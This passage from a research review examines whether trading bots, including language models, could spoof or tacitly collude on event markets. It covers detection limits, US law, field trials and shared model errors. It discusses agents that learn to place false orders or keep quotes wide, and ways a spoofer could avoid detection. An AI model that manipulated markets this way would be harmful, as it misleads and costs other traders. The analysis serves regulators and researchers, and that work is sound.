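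This conduct resembles spoofing because other traders respond to demand that turns out not to exist. Unlike a spoofer, however, the trader is glad to have the order fill if the price then moves in their favor. The order is closer to the large bids in Cartea and colleagues' model that a market maker hopes will fill, except that here the trader can reverse a fill if the price moves against them.

### How a spoofing sequence would look in public data

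No regulator or exchange appears to have published a case of spoofing on an event market. This is only weak evidence that spoofing is rare, because outsiders could hardly recognise it. The spoofer in the earlier thin-book example left these traces.

| Step | Public order book feed | Blockchain record |
|---|---|---|
| The trader offers 300 contracts at 63¢ | 300 more on sale at 63¢ | Nothing |
| The trader bids for 3,000 at 58¢ | 3,000 more wanted at 58¢ | Nothing |
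| Others buy the 350 on sale at 61¢ and 62¢ | Quantity falls at both prices | Wallets, prices and direction |
| Others buy the trader's 300 at 63¢ | 300 fewer on sale at 63¢ | The trader's wallet, as seller |
| The trader cancels the bid | 3,000 fewer wanted at 58¢ | Nothing |

The public feed doesn't show whether the same trader placed the bid at 58 cents and the offer at 63, and it would show the same sequence if a market maker had withdrawn a genuine quote. The blockchain identifies the seller but doesn't record orders that never trade. Only Polymarket's full list of orders by account links the bid to the offer, and Polymarket keeps that list private. Byrd's detector scored the actions of a single trader, so it could not run on the public feed.

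Spoofers can also place false orders at several prices within milliseconds, as *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning (2025)* describes. On an event market, they can split these orders further between the Yes and No contracts.

The blockchain record still helps in two ways. If somebody sells into part of the false bid before its owner cancels, the wallet behind the bid becomes public, and anyone can check whether the same wallet was selling at the time. The record can also expose a repeated pattern. If 5% of all sales in a group of contracts come within seconds of a large bid that then vanishes, for example, a wallet with a share of 40% over hundreds of sales deserves a closer look. But a careful spoofer would bid from one wallet and sell from another, and the wash-trading clusters show how easily people create wallets. Timing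 is also imprecise, because new blocks arrive only about every two seconds.

Kalshi and the CFTC can do better, because Kalshi knows which account placed each order. According to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026), Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades by mid-May 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The count comes from two unnamed sources, one of whom said Kalshi had passed some of the trades to the CFTC. The monthly rate rose at least fivefold, while Kalshi's trading volume more than tripled in six months. The rise may partly reflect closer monitoring or a change in what Kalshi looks for. The article is about insider trading and does not mention spoofing.

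Even with account names, an investigator needs to know what ordinary trading in a contract looks like. Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026), consultants at the Brattle Group, explain in *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* why this is hard to establish for event contracts. For a share or a futures contract, investigators compare trading in the suspicious period with trading in a clean period or in similar instruments. A contract on whether the US will acquire part of Greenland has no close equivalent. Many contracts close within weeks or months, so they have little trading history. The people who might hold inside information or influence the result also differ from one contract to the next.

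The last difficulty matters less for spoofing, since a spoofer needs no inside information. The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem, because a cancellation rate that would be suspicious in a contract on next year's budget may be normal during a football match.

### Intent under US derivatives law

Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has prohibited spoofing by name, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The prohibition covers conduct on exchanges registered with the CFTC. These include Kalshi but not Polymarket's offshore exchange, the source of nearly all the field data above. Moving the price of Bitcoin in the last seconds of a five-minute contract is a different practice, because it changes which side wins rather than what traders believe about supply and demand.

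In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC wrote that reckless trading is not spoofing. However, the same part of the Act forbids conduct during a market's closing period that shows reckless disregard for orderly trading.

A written program can be evidence of its owner's intent. In the 2015 trial that led to the first criminal conviction for spoofing, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked him for software that placed large orders as decoys. A firm that deploys a learning agent gives no such instruction, and its staff may not know that the agent has learned to place false orders. The firm might at worst be reckless for failing to test the agent, and the CFTC does not treat recklessness as enough for spoofing. The firm's legal position would be weaker if it had seen the agent's order records and left it running.

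CFTC Rule 180.1, which prohibits deceptive schemes carried out "intentionally or recklessly", might also apply to such a firm. Prosecutors would have to show that the orders deceived other traders and that somebody at the firm ignored an obvious risk that they would. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to an agent that learned to spoof on its own.

Exchanges are responsible for much of the daily policing. Ledgerwood and colleagues explain that a registered exchange must be able to detect, investigate and correct violations of its rules, and must not list contracts that are easy to manipulate. They urge the CFTC to enforce both requirements strictly when an exchange certifies a new event contract, and to ask in advance whether anyone could monitor it. That would be a lot of work at the rate exchanges now list contracts.

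In 2015 the CFTC proposed to directly regulate firms that run automated trading programs. It dropped the proposal in 2020 and instead required exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. Those requirements are mainly about malfunctioning software and sudden loss of service. A program that works as its owner intended and profits from misleading others falls under the ordinary rules on manipulation. The CFTC's chairman ordered new rules for event contracts in January 2026, and the agency began the formal rulemaking process in March.

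### Collusion without an agreement

Antitrust law is even harder to apply to tacit collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful. In *Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour. Two market-making bots that separately learned to keep their quotes wide, and to punish each other for narrowing them, have not made an agreement in this sense.

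Courts draw the line there because competitors are bound to notice each other's prices, and a judge cannot easily order a firm to ignore what it knows.

William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in 70 of 100 active Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The finding led the Justice Department to investigate, and in 1996 it sued 24 dealers and settled. Its case drew on taped telephone calls in which dealers pressed others to keep to the convention. Learning agents that reach the same result make no calls that could be taped. Language-model agents that keep notes might leave similar evidence in their logs, but a note about matching a rival's price cut describes a strategy, not an agreement.

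The legal position changes when competitors use the same supplier. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, arguing that landlords had agreed to share private data through the software and align their rents. A similar claim could be brought over bots that get their instructions from one vendor with access to all their trading records, as in Tian's experiment. It would be much harder to bring if the bots only shared a language model.

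Harrington proposed to get around the problem by making certain pricing programs illegal in themselves. A court would ask whether the program rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones, which an investigator could test by feeding it invented prices. Forced-deviation tests are a version of this procedure. A regulator could get the necessary access to the program with a subpoena. Over-pruned agents would pass because they don't punish anyone.

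## Field trials: language models trading real money

Public trading records don't show what kind of program runs an account, so the clearest evidence on language-model traders comes from researchers who gave models funded accounts and published the results.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes, and buy or sell contracts. All six had the same prompt and the same list of 29 series of contracts, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

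All six lost money. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts, and they lost much less there.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions that won | Kalshi return, 57 days | Polymarket return, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
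| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | no trades |

Zhang and colleagues blame the losses mainly on poor forecasts and report that models that did more research did no better. Trading costs must also have played a part. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event settled, and the usual spread was 2 to 5 cents. Under the fee schedule that Arora and Malpani (2026) applied to their test agent in *PredictionMarketBench*, accepting an offer near 50 cents on Kalshi costs another 1.75 cents. At that price, buying a contract and selling it again therefore cost 5.5 to 8.5 cents, even if the price had not moved.

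The contrast between the exchanges is smaller than Zhang and colleagues report. They compare an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket with one of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their own account values show a smaller Kalshi loss. The average Kalshi account was down 13.8% by 14 February and 24% by 9 March, a fall of about 12% over those 23 days. The models also traded only about a third as often on Polymarket. The study's highest win rate, 71.4% for Grok 4.20 on Polymarket, comes from an account with 18 trades, so it must mean either five wins out of seven or ten out of fourteen. The same model had gained 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, which suggests that two months is too short to rank the models.

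Newer models may forecast better. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), six of eight models that could look up information did about as well as the market price on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. A trader whose forecasts are only as accurate as the market price still loses money to the spread and fees.

The models in the Kalshi trial made similar bets. Weather contracts accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, because daily temperature contracts settle often. The list had only five weather series, so several models must often have bet on the same day's temperature in the same city. On 11 February, Grok 4.20 lost 9% in just over five hours when several related positions settled against it. Claude had its worst day of the trial on the same date, losing 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two models held the same side of the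 same contract.

The models could only place orders that traded immediately. Because they could not leave orders in the book, they could not spoof or keep their quotes wide alongside a rival's. The prompt suggested "market-making", but it used the term for buying contracts and reselling them before settlement. Zhang and colleagues plan to add limit orders, which can wait in the book.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the agents' positions were too small to influence prices, but they offer no measurement. They report that orders often failed because nobody was selling at the price the model wanted. With a 15% limit, a model could buy 3,000 contracts at 50 cents, three times the size of the order that raised the best offer by nine cents in the earlier thin-book example.

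### Bet sizing outside the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, argue that a language model should estimate probabilities and that ordinary code should decide how much to bet. Their system, Raven-Agent, ranks contracts by expected return per month and sizes each bet with the Kelly rule. If a contract costs *q* and the model thinks it will pay out with probability *p*, the rule bets this share of the account:

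(p − q) / (1 − q)

If *p* is correct, betting this share makes the account grow fastest in the long run. Raven-Agent bets only a quarter of it because *p* is an estimate. In March 2026, a No contract on crude oil reaching $100 by the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and the model estimated an 82% chance that it would pay out. The full Kelly bet was (0.82 − 0.346)/(1 − 0.346), or 72.5% of the account, and a quarter of that is 18.1%. The code also limits the amount at risk per trade, per event and overall, and stops opening new positions after large losses.

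Wang and colleagues applied five betting rules to forecasts the system had already made on Polymarket, so that they could test the rules separately from the forecasts.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that beat the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with larger bets where the forecast was further from the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the gap exceeded five points | 48 | −9.3% |
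| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same filtered trades, with quarter-Kelly bets | 42 | +15.9% |

The second row gives the strongest reason not to let the model set bet sizes. The bets lost most where the model disagreed most with the market, so a model that sized its bets by its own confidence would have staked the most on its worst forecasts. Wang and colleagues report that the models in the Kalshi trial often did not follow the risk advice in their prompts, while the limits written into the code held.

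The profit in the last row is less convincing. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so the profit depended on a betting rule making up for poor forecasts over 42 trades. When the researchers added 90 trades from an earlier version and bet $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with a margin of error from −4.5% to 16.1%.

Raven-Agent's live account had made $53.92, with $251.01 still in open positions, but its 20 predictions are too few to tell skill from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. Even that advantage is large, since a forecaster who always knew the true probability would have it only if the market price were wrong by about 14 percentage points every time (0.14² is roughly 0.02).

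Like the models in the Kalshi trial, Raven-Agent never left orders in the book. Its orders either filled completely at once or did not trade.

### Training on a live exchange

None of these traders was trained by reinforcement learning on a live exchange, which Wang and colleagues consider infeasible on a large scale. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and assumes that mistakes do little harm, but each experimental trade on an event market spends real money, and the market may take days to settle.

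The argument is strong for a program that has to learn which events will happen, but weaker for one that learns to profit from short-term price moves, because a spoofer knows within seconds or minutes whether its false order worked. The number of trades needed can also be within reach. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) describes an account called swisstony that made about 5.7 million trades in less than a year. That is well short of the 20 million rounds that even the fastest Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' trading game needed, but far more than the 40,000 answers from which Tran and Yu's small models learned to match a cheater.

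A bigger obstacle is that nobody can rerun a real market, as Tran and Yu reran theirs in training. Each situation on an exchange occurs only once, so a program that makes money after placing a large bid can't tell whether the bid or the news moved the price. The program also has to place large orders to learn what they do, and any false ones would mislead real traders while it was still learning.

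Training a model on questions that have already resolved risks no money, but it may teach the wrong skill. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training a model to predict outcomes more accurately could make its trading less profitable, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

### What a replayed order book can test

Arora and Malpani offer a cheaper test. They recorded four Kalshi markets in January 2026, on Bitcoin's price, New York's temperature and two football games, and built a simulator that replays every trade and order-book change. An agent can place market orders or limit orders, and its limit orders queue behind existing ones. The simulator charges fees, and the same agent gets the same result every time.

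Three agents each traded with $1,000 per market. A simple script that buys when the price falls well below its recent average made $66.68 in total, nearly all of it on Bitcoin. An agent that traded at random lost $5.13. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, lost $110.62 because it traded heavily and held losing contracts to settlement. Four markets are too few to rank trading methods, but the set-up can be used to test whether an agent accounts for fees, how it sizes its bets and whether it saves money by waiting in the queue.

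Replaying recorded order books is not suitable for studying spoofing. If an agent adds the false bid for 3,000 contracts from the earlier example to a recorded book, the recorded buyers arrive or stay away exactly as they did on the day, because they never saw the bid. Without a reaction, the false bid can only lose money, so an agent trained on replays would learn not to spoof. Its reason not to spoof would disappear on a live exchange, where other programs react to the book.

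Replays also leave out retaliation. If two market makers kept their quotes wide in the recording, an agent that undercuts them wins their customers without any response from them. Replay training therefore rewards undercutting even where it would start a price war, and a successful agent may look more competitive than it would be against live rivals. Researchers can add simulated traders that react, as Byrd did, but the results then depend on how they programmed those traders. Arora and Malpani list strategic interaction with other agents as one of their simulator's omissions.

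### How alike the models' forecasts are

Language-model bots may trade alike simply because they make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

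That comparison exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two programs that each forecast a random number between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. Independent forecasters with some skill would have a lower correlation, so the models probably do share mistakes, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show how many.

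Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a better measure, the correlation of squared errors, on which the two random programs would score zero. They gave 3,000 Polymarket questions to four Claude models and two Qwen models. The average correlation was 0.42 for questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.62 for questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 on, when the models were less likely to have seen the answers. Most of the increase came from the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious forecasts. Some of their training data ran past June 2025, however, and none of the models could look anything up, so bots that search for news could agree more or less.

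Errors are even more correlated between copies of the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68. Ten forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, or about 1.4 here. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

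In *TimeSeek* (2026), the errors of ten models had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the errors of the market price, so some of the models' mistakes were not already in the price. If several bots share such a mistake, their trades can make the price less accurate.

### How many accounts are automated

Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, examined 2.35 million wallets that traded on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. It counted a wallet as automated if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets were automated by this definition, but they accounted for 63% of trades and 28% of the money traded. In August, almost half of the money traded had such a wallet on at least one side. Their share was 55% in markets with less than 15 minutes left and 16% in markets with more than a week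 to go.

Other counts differ because they use different definitions. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports an analysis in which bots accounted for 5% of wallets and 75% of volume. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of about 12,000 accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, but it drew its sample from recent trades in ten busy events, which favours active accounts. Kalshi doesn't publish comparable data on its users.

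These figures provide almost no evidence about language models. A wallet that trades every second or two probably follows simple rules, while Bitquery's test would count an agent that decides every 15 to 45 minutes, like those in the Kalshi trial, as an ordinary trader. The number of language-model accounts is unknown but probably growing. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

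### Effects on one another

None of these trials measured how the agents affected each other. The six models in the Kalshi trial traded from separate accounts in the same markets, so some may have traded with each other, but Zhang and colleagues leave markets made up of AI agents to future work. Raven-Agent traded alone. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, agents submit forecasts without trading, and the forecasts stay hidden until the deadline.

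*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes a system that does respond directly to other traders. Its agents look for skilled Polymarket wallets, check the reasons for a purchase and copy it, sometimes with real money. The median gap between the prices of the original trade and the copy was one cent per contract. The study did not measure whether the copies moved the price or changed what the original trader did next.

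No regulator, exchange or researcher appears to have published a case of language-model bots colluding or spoofing on an event market. The field trials can't settle whether such bots do so, because their agents had no way to leave an order in the book. Customers' own bots may not have that restriction. Anyone looking for false orders from those bots in public data would first have to work out which accounts the bots run.

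## What carries over to many language-model bots in thin event markets

The results from simulated markets depended on conditions the researchers built in, such as two traders who interact forever, or victims who never stop trusting the order book. Event markets satisfy some of these conditions but not others. The table's fourth column gives the likely effect in event markets, and the fifth rates the evidence for it. Most of these effects are inferences, because nobody has tested them on a real exchange.

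| Condition | Where it mattered | Event markets | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few competitors | Nearly all collusion experiments had two agents | The median Polymarket contract has the equivalent of 32 equal market makers, but a few contracts depend on one to three | Less collusion, except in the most concentrated contracts | Moderate |
| Visible cheating | Tran and Yu's traders failed to punish when they saw only total orders | Traders see quotes, but not whose they are | Less collusion among informed traders, unclear for market makers | Moderate |
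| Little uninformed trading | Dou and colleagues' agents learned price triggers only there | Varies by contract | Cheating is easier to see only if price impact stays low | Weak |
| No known last round | Theory of trigger strategies | Most contracts have a closing date, but many belong to a series | Less collusion within a contract, possibly some across a series | Theory and one indirect experiment |
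| Long practice against one rival | Q-learners trained together for at least hundreds of thousands of periods, and most undercut an unfamiliar rival | Short contracts, changing rivals, and real money lost on every experiment | Less learned collusion | Strong for Q-learners, weak for language models |
| Traders who react to resting orders | Byrd's spoofer profited from ten of them | Number unknown | More spoofing where such bots are common | Weak |
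| Agents can leave orders in the book | Byrd's and Cartea and colleagues' simulations | Exchanges allow it, but the field trials did not | No spoofing by bots that can only trade immediately | Strong |
| No news that settles the question | The same two simulations | One headline can make a false bid very costly | Less spoofing | Theory only |
| Agents run the same model | Copies of a model make similar forecasting errors | Probably common, but no exchange reports it | More shared error, unclear for collusion | Moderate for error, weak for collusion |

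### More bots

In the earlier cartel example with ten bots, holding back together roughly triples each bot's profit, and cheating on the others triples it again. The two factors are equal for any number of bots. With *I* bots, the factor is

g = (I + 1)² / 4I

The ratio g is 1.125 for two bots and 13 for fifty. The cartel holds only if δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is the earlier threshold simplified. A larger group gains more from restraint, but each member's gain from cheating grows by the same factor.

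Even a large group of market-making bots may be patient enough to collude. A bot that can answer a rival's quote within seconds values the next round almost as much as this one, so its discount factor δ is close to 1 until the contract is about to close. Even 32 equal market makers could reach the δ of 0.97 they would need. An informed bot is less patient, because its information may be public by the next round.

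The harder requirement is that all the bots settle on the same wide quote and respond when one of them narrows it. Experiments show little sign that larger groups manage this. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, five sellers failed to settle on a price within 1,000 periods. They also cite a field study by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted one. Anyone with an account can trade event contracts, so a group of bots can rarely count on facing no outside competitors.

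### Two kinds of thinness

A market can be thin because few orders are resting in the book, which helps a spoofer, or because few uninformed traders are active. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, simulated a market with 24 ordinary traders, a market maker and a spoofer. Half of the ordinary traders used recent orders to estimate which prices would trade, and the rest ignored the order book. The spoofer bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid and offered one unit for sale. The researchers varied liquidity by changing the market maker's spread and the gaps between its orders, and averaged the results over 40,000 runs.

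Spoofing was much more profitable in the less liquid markets and hurt the other traders more. In the liquid markets, spoofers had to accept smaller profits per sale and behaved more like ordinary traders. One version of the spoofer used reinforcement learning, but only to learn what price to ask for its unit. The false bid was built in, so the experiment does not show whether a program would discover spoofing by itself.

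Two features of the simulation limit what it implies for event contracts. First, the market maker set its quotes around an estimate of the asset's true value, so extra liquidity also meant more orders from a trader that the false bid could not mislead. A market maker in an obscure event contract may know little beyond what is in the order book. Second, the traders who used the book ignored it when there had been fewer than four trades or when one side was empty. These conditions were rare in the simulation but would be common in a nearly abandoned contract, so a spoofer there might have nobody to mislead. The easiest targets are probably contracts with a thin book and at least a few active bots.

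The second kind of thinness appears to help a cartel, because Dou and colleagues' agents learned price triggers only when uninformed trading was light. Tran and Yu prove that in Kyle's original market the amount of uninformed trading changes only the scale. Suppose that uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 100 contracts and move the price by 0.01 cent each. A cartel member that buys 150 contracts instead of 100 raises the price by half a cent, when ordinary noise is one cent. If uninformed trading halves, there are two possibilities:

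- The price impact stays the same. Noise falls to half a cent, so the cheating stands out twice as much.
- Market makers double the price impact, as in Kyle's solution. The bots halve their orders, the cheat's extra purchase still moves the price by half a cent, and noise is still one cent. Cheating is as hard to see as before, and the cartel's profit falls from $100 to $50.

Dou and colleagues' market was of the first type because other investors kept the price impact low. An event contract with professional market makers is closer to the second type, so a lack of uninformed trading leaves less profit to share without making cheating easier to detect.

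Fees also matter more when profits are small, and they can make competing bots look as if they are colluding. Ten competing bots in the example earn only 1.8 cents per contract before fees. With a fee of 1.75 cents per contract, about what Kalshi charges for contracts priced near 50 cents, they would buy 1,659 contracts in total instead of 1,818. A researcher who left the fee out of the competitive benchmark would calculate a collusion index of 0.19, even though the bots were competing as hard as before.

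### Closing dates and repeated meetings

The argument that a known closing date rules out tacit collusion depends on bots reasoning backwards from the last round, which language models may not do. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 4,076 simulated prediction markets in which three language models took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. In some markets they could post public comments, which they often used to hide what they knew. A trader that plans ahead would hide its information until its last turn, when it loses nothing by being honest.

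The agents did become more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds, but they went back to hiding information in between. Galanis concludes that they behaved as if the game were ending earlier than it did. However, the third trader took all three of those turns, and its place in the order may have made it more open. The first two traders did not become more honest on their own last turns in six-round markets, which is better evidence that the agents were not planning backwards.

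Telling the models to maximise profit over all rounds instead of only the current one did not change the accuracy of the final prices. But GPT-5.2 stopped following its rule of matching price cuts when Tran and Yu told it that only the current period counted. A closing date might therefore weaken a bot's threats if the prompt draws attention to it, and have little effect otherwise. Neither experiment tested price wars near a closing date.

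When one contract closes, the same bots may meet again in the next. Suppose ten bots trade a daily series of contracts and several one-off contracts that are about to close. A bot that cheats in the last round of a one-off contract gains $20.25, and the others can't punish it there. But they can end their restraint in the daily series, where restraint is worth $6.69 per round to each bot. With a δ of 0.95, losing that for good costs the cheat about $127 in present value, which is enough to deter it from cheating in the series and five closing contracts at once for a gain of $121.50.

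Retaliation only works if the other traders can identify the cheat and remember it. Polymarket reveals a trader's wallet only after settlement, and Kalshi's public data never reveals the account. A prompted bot that starts every contract with blank notes cannot retaliate for what happened in earlier ones.

A bot that carries over its notes might lose money twice through bad luck, write that it should avoid large orders in weather contracts, and then follow that advice for months. This would resemble over-pruning, and nobody appears to have tested for it.

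### Copies of one model

Bots that share a model can trade alike without holding back from competing. Suppose ten copies all believe that the 50-cent contract has a 70% chance of paying out, when the true chance is 55%. They compete as before, so each buys about 182 contracts and the price rises to about 68 cents. Each contract is worth only 55 cents on average, so together the copies lose about $240 on average.

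| | Contracts bought | Price | Expected result if the chance is 70% | Expected result if the chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bot alone, or ten in a cartel | 1,000 | 60¢ | +$100 | −$50 |
| Ten competing copies | 1,818 | 68.2¢ | +$33 | −$240 |

Ten copies of a bot that buy the same contract within minutes of each other score exactly 0 on the collusion index, although they might look like a cartel. A cartel would have bought less, lost $50 and left the price five points too high instead of 13. When the bots' shared belief is wrong, competition makes the price less accurate. The nine extra copies add no information but push the price much further than a single bot would.

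A forced-deviation test could distinguish a cartel from copies of a bot that share an error. If one bot in a cartel is forced to buy more than its share, the others should retaliate. Copies that share an error have no reason to retaliate, but they should all change their orders if they receive a different news story.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports the closest experiment to this example. Between 5 and 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded on the answers to quiz questions through an automated market maker that raised the price with every purchase. Each copy saw the price before trading and bought only if it was more confident than the price implied. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not noticeably improve the market's accuracy, and the copies were still worth fewer than two independent forecasters. Seeing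 the price did little to correct them because they typically reported 90% to 100% confidence.

The researchers attributed much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late training stage that teaches a model to favour answers raters preferred. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Errors by bots from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of these bots are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Quiz questions about common misconceptions probably exaggerate shared errors, and the copies could not search for news.

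Copies of a model can share a mistake without agreeing exactly. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), copies of one model traded an asset whose true value the researchers knew. Price bubbles did not form with every model, but when they did, the copies made noticeably different predictions whose average was still far from the true value.

Adding language-model traders can also make prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language models, random traders and a market maker. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. These models judged correctly whether the price was too high or too low. That judgment is harder for an event contract, because nobody can observe the true probability before the event.

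Galanis's markets fall in between, since each trader knew only part of the answer and had to infer the rest from the others' trades. In the easiest version, a contract paid $1 if at least two of three facts were true, and each trader knew one fact. If the first trader's fact was true, it should have moved the price to 75 cents. The second trader could infer this from the price and, if its own fact was also true, move the price to $1. The median market was almost exactly right in this version. In the hardest version, which required longer chains of inference, the median price gave the correct outcome a probability of only 50%. Stronger models tested in April 2026 did no better on the hardest version on average, although their markets more often ended near 50 cents instead of at a price that strongly favored the wrong answer.

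### How closely models follow a displayed price

A bot that treats the market price as evidence is less likely to repeat its own mistakes, but it may adopt the market's. *JockeyBench* (2026) tested five models on 324 horse races, with and without the latest odds. Without the odds, the models placed 2,200 to 2,500 bets per run that looked profitable, and lost 40% to 48% of the money staked. With the odds, their forecasts moved almost entirely to the market's, and three of the five no longer found any bet worth placing. They also stopped paying for other evidence about the races.

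Following the price is often sensible. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the price the "most powerful single input" for questions that have a market. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) technical report notes that the best language-model forecaster in an earlier study had the price in its prompt and still did worse than the price alone, with a Brier score of 0.109 against 0.096. AIA Forecaster also used the price, and scored 0.075. According to *TimeSeek*, models compare best with the market when its price is near 50 cents and worst when it strongly favours one outcome.

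The prompt influences how a model uses the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on which words a company would mention in an earnings call. The models' probabilities were more reliable when the prompt presented the price as a starting point to evaluate.

How much a model knows about the subject seems to matter even more. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was shown a number before estimating a quantity. On general-knowledge questions, the number had no effect on the typical answer. On questions about invented quantities, the model gave back almost exactly the number it had seen. The paper notes that this may be reasonable, because the model had no other information. If the same holds for event contracts, bots will rely most on the price of contracts they can find little news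 about. Those contracts are often thin, so their prices are cheap to move.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance and somebody's purchases push the price from 50 to 60 cents. Under the earlier price rule, ten competing bots that used only their own estimates of 50% would sell 909 contracts and bring the price back to 50.9 cents in one round. If they gave the price and their own estimates equal weight, they would put the chance at 55%, sell 455 contracts and leave the price at 55.5 cents. They would need four rounds to bring the price within a cent of 50. Bots that adopted the price as their estimate would not trade, and the price would stay at 60 cents.

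In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with rule-based bettors. A wealthy bettor with a mistaken belief moved the price roughly in proportion to its share of the money in the market. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other bettors followed the price and were slow to learn. Galanis cites an experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly changed the prices of 817 real prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days. Those traders were people, so the result does not show what bots would do.

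### Which bots a false order could mislead

Spoofing usually targets bots that read the order book, but it is unclear how language models would react to a false order. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) finds that models misunderstand how order books change, which biases their forecasts and makes them see patterns that do not exist. A model that misreads genuine orders might overreact to a large false bid, or might not understand what the bid is meant to suggest.

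A bot that ignores the quantities in the book can still be misled by the prices. Many programs use the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which is easy to move when the spread is wide. In a contract with a best bid of 20 cents and a best offer of 47, a spread as wide as some that Dubach found, the midpoint is 33.5 cents. Somebody who bids 46 cents for a single contract raises the midpoint to 46.5 cents and risks only those 46 cents. A developer can avoid this by ignoring very small orders or by using the price of recent trades, although wash trading can distort that too.

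The effect of a false price depends on how the bot uses it. If the bot takes the price as its own forecast, it has no reason to trade that contract and loses nothing there. It may still lose money if it uses the price to trade a related contract or the same question on another exchange. A bot that combines the price with its own optimistic estimate may buy from the spoofer directly.

A false order is more effective when many traders are copies of the same bot, since an order that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. The spoofer in the original thin-book example needed others to buy 650 contracts in total, so ten copies buying 65 each would have been enough. No published experiment appears to have tested false orders on a group of language-model traders. A simple experiment would offer the same bots the same contract with and without the large false bid and compare what they buy.
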